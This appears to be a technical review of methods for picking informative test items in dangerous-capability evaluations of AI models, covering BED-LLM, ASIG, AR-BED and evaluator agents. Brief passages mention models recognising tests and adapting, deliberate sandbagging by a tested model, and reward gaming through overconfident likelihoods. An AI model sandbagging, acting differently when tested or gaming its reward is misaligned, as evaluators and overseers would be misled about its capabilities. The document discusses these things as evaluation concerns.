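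Some prompt-writing tools revise prompts using "textual gradients", which are criticisms written by a language model. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that these tools often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave. The tools' success is therefore not evidence that gradient-based design works on text.

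### Two kinds of gradient

An evaluator could calculate a gradient through the tested model to see how a small change to an item would affect that model's chance of answering correctly, or through the response model to see how the change would affect the expected information gain.

Choosing items requires only the second. A gradient through the tested model has the same drawbacks as simulating with that model. It reflects only the model's own ability, and computing it requires the run that the evaluator was deciding whether to do.

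To get a gradient through the response model, the evaluator can train a network that predicts an item's difficulty b and discrimination a from its vector representation x, using items that a calibration panel has already answered. The chain rule then gives

∂EIG/∂x = (∂EIG/∂b)(∂b/∂x) + (∂EIG/∂a)(∂a/∂x)

This formula does not involve the tested model. The evaluator could also use open-weight models of roughly known ability as stand-ins and differentiate through them.

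The formula has the weakness that DiffBED exposed. Suppose a model's ability is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the item's difficulty is 0. Raising the predicted discrimination from 2 to 6 raises the computed gain from 0.47 to 0.98 bits, so gradient ascent will move toward wordings for which the network predicts very high discrimination. If an item with a predicted discrimination of 6 has a real discrimination of 0.5, its true gain is only 0.04 bits, and the other 0.93 bits come from the network's overconfidence. A network trained on a few hundred items could easily be that wrong about a wording unlike any of them.

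Gradients through the tested model are useful for elicitation. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, attacks that use a model's internals can reveal dangerous capabilities that testers miss when they see only inputs and outputs. They distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the evaluator can do |
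|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of tokens and some internal activations, and fine-tune on custom data |
| White-box | Also see gradients and all activations, and fine-tune with a custom loss function |

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, and often for only days. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have a reason to limit access, since gradients and activations make it easier to reverse-engineer a model. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, or by having evaluators work on site.

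Access may be improving. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argued that black-box tests are no longer enough for hidden behaviours such as deception, because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, would assess its models on site in a secure environment.

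Grey-box access already helps considerably with choosing items, because the probability the tested model assigns to the right option can replace many pass/fail runs. Gradients through the tested model would add little.

### Agent tasks

A gradient through the tested model would also stop at the first tool call in an agent task. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the result. The result has no derivative with respect to the command, because a command with one wrong character usually fails altogether.

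The toolkit by Kerrigan and colleagues includes a general score-function estimator for outcomes that can't be differentiated, and they used it to extend two recent methods to discrete outcomes. Random outcomes are therefore a smaller problem than the lack of a formula for how the probability of each outcome depends on the design. The estimator needs this formula, and nobody has one for a cyber range with 20 machines.

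Without one, the evaluator would have to run the task at two neighbouring settings and compare the pass rates. Distinguishing a pass rate of 50% from one of 55% by two standard errors takes about 800 runs at each setting. At $85 a run, estimating a single slope would cost $136,000, and the estimate would apply only at the tested model's level of ability.

A few settings of an agent task, such as the token budget, are continuous. If a panel of models had run the task with several budgets, a response model could include the budget and would have a derivative with respect to it. But with only one or two such settings, the evaluator can calculate the expected information gain for a dozen values and pick the best.

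### The nearest published work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a gradient-based method that designs items for a dangerous-capability test by expected information gain. DiffBED has the most relevant mathematics, but it designs images for simulated people to respond to. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* is closer in format because it rewards a language model for writing informative questions. It trains the model on Twenty Questions and also tests it on medical diagnosis. The gradient updates the model that writes the questions and doesn't pass through a tested model or a fitted response curve.

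Most other research on informative questions in natural language has a language model write a batch of candidates and then picks the one with the highest estimated information gain. Saravanan and colleagues compare this approach to the ranking method that did slightly better than theirs on the shoes.

An evaluator could use DiffBED's tilted distribution for text without calculating a gradient. A language model would write the candidates, and the evaluator would pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(α × EIG). If one realistic item in ten is informative, as in the example above, 50 candidates would include about five informative ones. If only one in 100,000 were informative, this method would need far too many candidates, and a gradient that could guide the writing would be much more useful.

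## Language models that write and rank the questions

One way to avoid needing a gradient through the text is to have a language model write candidate questions, then choose among them by expected information gain. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) developed a version that needs no training and tested it mostly on Twenty Questions. The comparison of information gain with answer entropy described earlier comes from their experiments.

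### One turn of BED-LLM

Suppose the questioner is trying to identify a celebrity and knows that he is male and was born in the 20th century. The language model first lists people who fit, such as Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley. BED-LLM aims for 15 of these hypotheses, requests them in a single, deliberately varied list, and gives them equal probability.

A consistency filter then checks the list against the answers so far. For each hypothesis and each earlier question, the language model estimates how probable the recorded answer would be if the hypothesis were true. The filter drops a hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. If too few hypotheses remain, the method generates more, for up to three rounds. Hypotheses that pass the filter stay on the list for the next turn unless the new answer contradicts them.

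Next, the language model sees the surviving hypotheses and writes 15 questions that should split them into roughly equal groups. For every question and hypothesis, it gives the probability of each answer, and the estimator for outcomes that can be enumerated turns these probabilities into a gain. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers, in bits:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy once the person is known | Gain |
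|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The method asks whether the person is European, adds the answer to the history and starts again. If only one hypothesis is left, it asks whether that hypothesis is correct.

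The list of hypotheses can be short because only the ranking of the questions matters. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with ten hypotheses as with 85.

### Why the hypothesis comes before the answer

BED-LLM picks a person first and then predicts the answer to the question for that person. It could instead predict the answer first and then the person given that answer. In a consistent probability model, the two orders give the same joint distribution, by Bayes' rule. A language model makes a separate prediction for each prompt, so its two joint distributions usually differ.

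The better order depends on where the language model expresses uncertainty well. The calculation needs only samples of whatever comes first, but it needs the full distribution of whatever comes second, because it takes that distribution's entropy. That distribution covers only "yes" and "no" if the hypothesis comes first, but it covers every famous person if the answer comes first, and language models represent such a distribution badly. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 names independently after two questions, most of the draws fell on a few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Judging by the entropy of those draws, the questioner would seem to have nearly solved the game.

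Starting with the hypothesis is also natural for a pass/fail item, because the item has only two possible outcomes, while a model could have many different sets of skills. It could be better to start with the outcome if the outcome were a page of free text and the evaluator only wanted to know whether the model had one particular skill.

The simplest way to update beliefs is to put the questions and answers in the prompt and ask for new hypotheses, but this alone is unreliable. In a guessing game, GPT-4o-mini was told that the person was male and associated with civil rights, yet its 15 proposed names included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the answers in such a game are deliberately different from one another, which makes them hard to combine. Second, examples in a prompt mostly help a language model recognise a task it knows from training,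 but here the model has to learn from new facts.

The next table averages the success rates that Choudhury and colleagues report for six language models and three categories. Each variant changes one part of the method. The times are for 100 games about animals with Qwen2.5-72B.

| Version | Average success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71% | 2 h 29 min |
| Answer first, then hypothesis | 42% | 41 h 14 min |
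| No consistency filter | 27% | 3 h 11 min |
| Language model judges which question is best | 39% | 45 min |
| Direct prompting for the next question | 30% | 26 min |

Without the filter, the method did worse than direct prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations, so calculating information gain from bad beliefs can be worse than not calculating it. In the fourth row, a language model chose from the same candidate questions and lost most of the benefit, so evaluators who ask a language model which test item is most informative may also lose it. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) also found, on simulated science problems, that fitting explicit models to the data worked better than having a language model learn from the data in its prompt.

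Choudhury and colleagues report that success rates were on average 37.4 percentage points higher than with direct prompting. Across the table's 18 combinations, the gain ranges from 16 points (Llama-3.1-8B on things) to 72 (Mistral Large on celebrities). The advantage persisted when a different language model gave the answers, so the questioner's likelihood doesn't have to match the answerer exactly.

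Film preferences were a harder test than Twenty Questions because a person's taste is vaguer than a name. For each of 200 real users, a language model turned the user's film ratings into a paragraph about their taste. A second language model played the user, and the questioner could ask it five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions and was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer gave no improvement over direct prompting.

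### Training the writer with information gain as a reward

BED-LLM repeats its whole calculation at every turn. In July 2026, *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* introduced ASIG, which moves the calculation into training, as Deep Adaptive Design does for conventional experiments. The language model learns to write an informative question directly, without repeating the calculation each turn.

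The question-writing model produces eight continuations of a half-finished game. Each continuation gets a reward, and training raises the probability of the tokens in those with above-average rewards and lowers it for the rest. This method, a form of the score-function gradient, changes the model's weights rather than the question, so it does not matter that text is discrete. The reward still depends on a likelihood that may be wrong.

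ASIG's reward has two parts. The first is the expected information gain of the first question, which ASIG calculates as BED-LLM does, with the writer's own hypotheses and likelihoods. The second covers three questions, and it adds 5 points for a correct guess and subtracts 1 for every question that doesn't end the game. For the first half of training, ASIG uses only the second part, because the untrained writer rarely makes a guess.

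The table shows the percentage of games won by two sizes of Qwen2.5 on categories that were not part of the training.

| Writer | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

ASIG takes no longer per game than the untrained model, while BED-LLM takes 25 to 36 times as long. Their success rates are harder to compare because the BED-LLM column comes from a reimplementation. Choudhury and colleagues reported 63% on the same list of animals with Llama-3.1-8B, a model about the size of the smaller Qwen. They also scored games more generously, by asking the model for an extra guess after the last question.

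It is also unclear how much of ASIG's improvement comes from information gain. The smaller writer learned to name specific candidates earlier in the game, which the second part of the reward directly encourages. The study did not train a writer on each part of the reward separately. The larger writer barely changed its behavior and improved by only two to four points.

To test whether the skill transfers, the ASIG team had the trained writers play the doctor in MediQ, a benchmark in which a doctor questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or other answer. The smaller writer's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its share of overconfident wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger writer's accuracy went from 54.1% to 54.2%. MediQ has about 1,400 cases, so the smaller writer's 0.9-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

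### A likelihood that the writer can't change

When the writer supplies its own likelihood, it can earn more reward without asking better questions. Suppose a question splits the hypotheses evenly, and the writer assigns 70% probability to the correct answer under each hypothesis. The computed gain is 0.12 bits. If training makes the writer more confident and raises that probability to 95%, the computed gain for the same question rises to 0.71 bits. This can happen even if training doesn't aim for overconfidence, because any change in the writer's confidence changes which questions count as good.

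Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, avoid the problem by fixing the hypotheses and the likelihood before training. Their method, AR-BED, uses a list of 200 equally probable animals. GPT-5, a separate and much stronger model, estimates the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal, and the reward is the exact information gain over the list. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) takes a similar precaution when training a model to ask users for clarification. It uses a frozen copy of the model to score how useful each answer is.

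AR-BED uses a small open model, Gemma 4 E4B, to write the questions. The model generates reasoning before each question, and the reward applies to both. AR-BED solved more games than BED-LLM or ASIG on animals, plants and countries, and about as many as ASIG on celebrities. A game took 39 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM, and a training step took about a third as long as ASIG's.

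This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate likelihood, because AR-BED also had a stronger judge, a fixed list of hypotheses and training for its reasoning, while this version of ASIG had no reward for winning. The reasoning does seem to matter, since a model trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants.

The list of hypotheses also had a large effect. Kriz and colleagues trained one writer with 100 varied animals and another with 100 mammals. "Is it a mammal?" has no information gain on a list of mammals, so the second writer got no reward for asking it. The second writer solved 16.7% of the animal games, compared with 41.3% for the first. It did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal. Doubling the varied list to 200 animals hardly changed the results on animals but raised success on plants from 28.0%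 to 40.7%.

Another experiment compared two rewards, the average information gain over all possible answers and the gain from the answer that came up. The average is less noisy, and it raised success on animals from 34.0% to 43.3% but lowered success on celebrities from 23.3% to 17.3%.

Kriz and colleagues also tested whether a reward that looks two steps ahead teaches planning. In an artificial diagnosis game, most tests work in only one of three settings. One other test reveals the setting but nothing about the disease, so a one-step reward gives it no value. After five tests, the model trained on the two-step reward identified the disease 75% of the time, compared with 30% for the model trained on the one-step reward, though each result comes from a single training run. In Twenty Questions, looking ahead added at most about 0.02 bits per question.

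For the medical test, Kriz and colleagues trained a new question-writing model on Twenty Questions games about diseases. The model then questioned MediQ's simulated patients, and GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the transcript. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases (four more correct diagnoses) and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from specialties not covered in training (five more).

Other evidence suggests that the skill transfers poorly. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a conventional Bayesian program that chooses questions by information gain. After training, the model fully worked out hidden logic circuits in 93% of cases, up from none, and needed 3.4 attempts instead of 32 to guess a word. But when the team left one kind of task out of the training, the model showed little of the skill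 on that kind of task. A model trained on guessing games may therefore be no better at writing capability tests.

### From hidden animals to sub-skills

To use this approach on an AI model, an evaluator would replace the list of animals with hypotheses about which sub-skills the model has. Suppose a cyber attack requires two skills, reading code to find a flaw and carrying out a long plan. A model may have both skills, only the first, only the second, or neither, and the evaluator gives each of these four cases a probability of 25%. A language model proposes four tasks, and a separate judge estimates how often a model in each case would pass each task. The expected information gains are in bits.

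| Task | Both | Code only | Planning only | Neither | Gain | Gain after a pass on the first task | Gain after a fail on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw in a short program | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.390 | used | used |
| Carry out a written 30-step plan | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Complete a small attack exercise | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.103 |
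| Answer a textbook question | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The first task's outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the model's skills would reduce that to 0.610 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.390 bits. If the model passes, the probability that it has both skills rises from 25% to 42.5%, and the attack exercise becomes the best next choice. If it fails, that probability drops to 7.5%, and the planning task is more informative.

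The evaluator should update with Bayes' rule and leave out BED-LLM's filter. The filter suits questions with definite answers, but a capable model can fail a task and a weak one can pass by luck. Under the filter's 0.2 limit, one lucky pass on the first task would permanently rule out both kinds of model that can't read code. If every task has a 10% chance of such a misleading result, the filter would keep the true hypothesis through ten tasks only 35% of the time.

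A table with 15 hypotheses and 15 tasks needs 225 judgements, which would cost about $20 at nine cents each. That is reasonable before an $85 agent run, but not for multiple-choice questions, since asking all 15 would cost $1.35. Training a model to write the questions would require far more judgements. AR-BED scored at least 32,000 questions during training. Running that many agent tasks once each would cost $2.7 million, so the reward would have to rely almost entirely on the judge.

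The largest gap in the evidence is how accurate such a judge would be. GPT-5 can correctly answer whether an elephant is a mammal, but predicting how often a model with good planning and poor code reading would pass a new task is much harder. Igoe and colleagues tested a related ability by showing language models real experimental results and asking how probable a biological hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. The models also overreacted to evidence. A smaller model trained to give calibrated probabilities gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model.

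The same overreaction would distort the table of tasks. If the judge estimated the pass rates on the planning task as 95% and 5% instead of 70% and 20%, the computed gain would be 0.71 bits and the evaluator would run that task first. After a pass, the evaluator would be 95% sure that the model can plan, when the correct figure is 78%. An evaluator can check for such errors by having the judge predict the calibration panel's existing results, and can then correct the judge or train it on those results.

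The hypotheses may also be wrong. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* points out that its method's probabilities hold only within the pool of hypotheses the language model proposed. For example, none of the four cases describes a model that reads code well in one programming language and badly in another. The mammals experiment suggests that missing a kind of hypothesis can seriously harm the results. One remedy is to add an "other" hypothesis with middling pass rates, whose probability rises if the results don't fit the rest.

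In the experiments with BED-LLM, ASIG and AR-BED, a language model questions simulated users or patients, or guesses hidden objects, and the answerer usually cooperates. A model under test may sandbag, or fail on purpose, so deliberate failure would need its own hypothesis. Capability tasks are also harder to write than questions like "Is it European?", which need no scoring rule, because each task needs a working environment and a reliable check of success.

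### Agents that search for failures

Language models can already write usable questions for testing other models, at least in multiple-choice form. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) used "evaluator agents" to write questions on subjects such as legal reasoning and common misconceptions. The agent sees which questions from an existing benchmark the tested model got right and wrong, often with the model's reasoning. It writes down possible weaknesses, such as trouble with clauses that contain several exceptions, and then writes a new question to exploit one of them.

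A second language model checks that each question is valid and hard, and rejects 40% to 70% of them. A similarity check removes another 20% to 50%. The agent receives the results of the remaining questions, revises its guess and tries again. An evaluation with 40 questions uses about a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, which would cost $8.40 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, or 21 cents a question. Questions written to make a strong model fail usually made weaker ones fail too.

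The agent looks for questions the model will get wrong, which aren't necessarily the most informative ones. The better it gets at this, the more predictable the results become. If an evaluator is already 95% sure that the model will fail, the outcome can provide at most 0.29 bits of information about anything. In the table of sub-skills, the agent would choose the attack exercise first because a model fails it 81% of the time on average, but finding the flaw in a short program provides over 60% more information. The failure rate on the agent's questions is also a poor guide to how the model does on ordinary ones.

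Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mainly need to know which dangerous tasks a model can do. A list of tasks the model fails helps find its weaknesses, but an agent that searched for the hardest task the model can pass would be more useful, because each success on a harder task raises the lower bound on the model's capability.

The two approaches could work together. An evaluator agent's guesses about a model's weaknesses are hypotheses about sub-skills, and Brown and colleagues' validity check would remove many broken questions before anyone ranked them. The combined method would have to drop the difficulty check, which rejects easier questions even when they are the most informative. Experts would still need to review the remaining questions. Brown and colleagues had people check only 20 questions. The majority agreed with the automatic judge on every one, but individual reviewers agreed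 with each other just 71% of the time.
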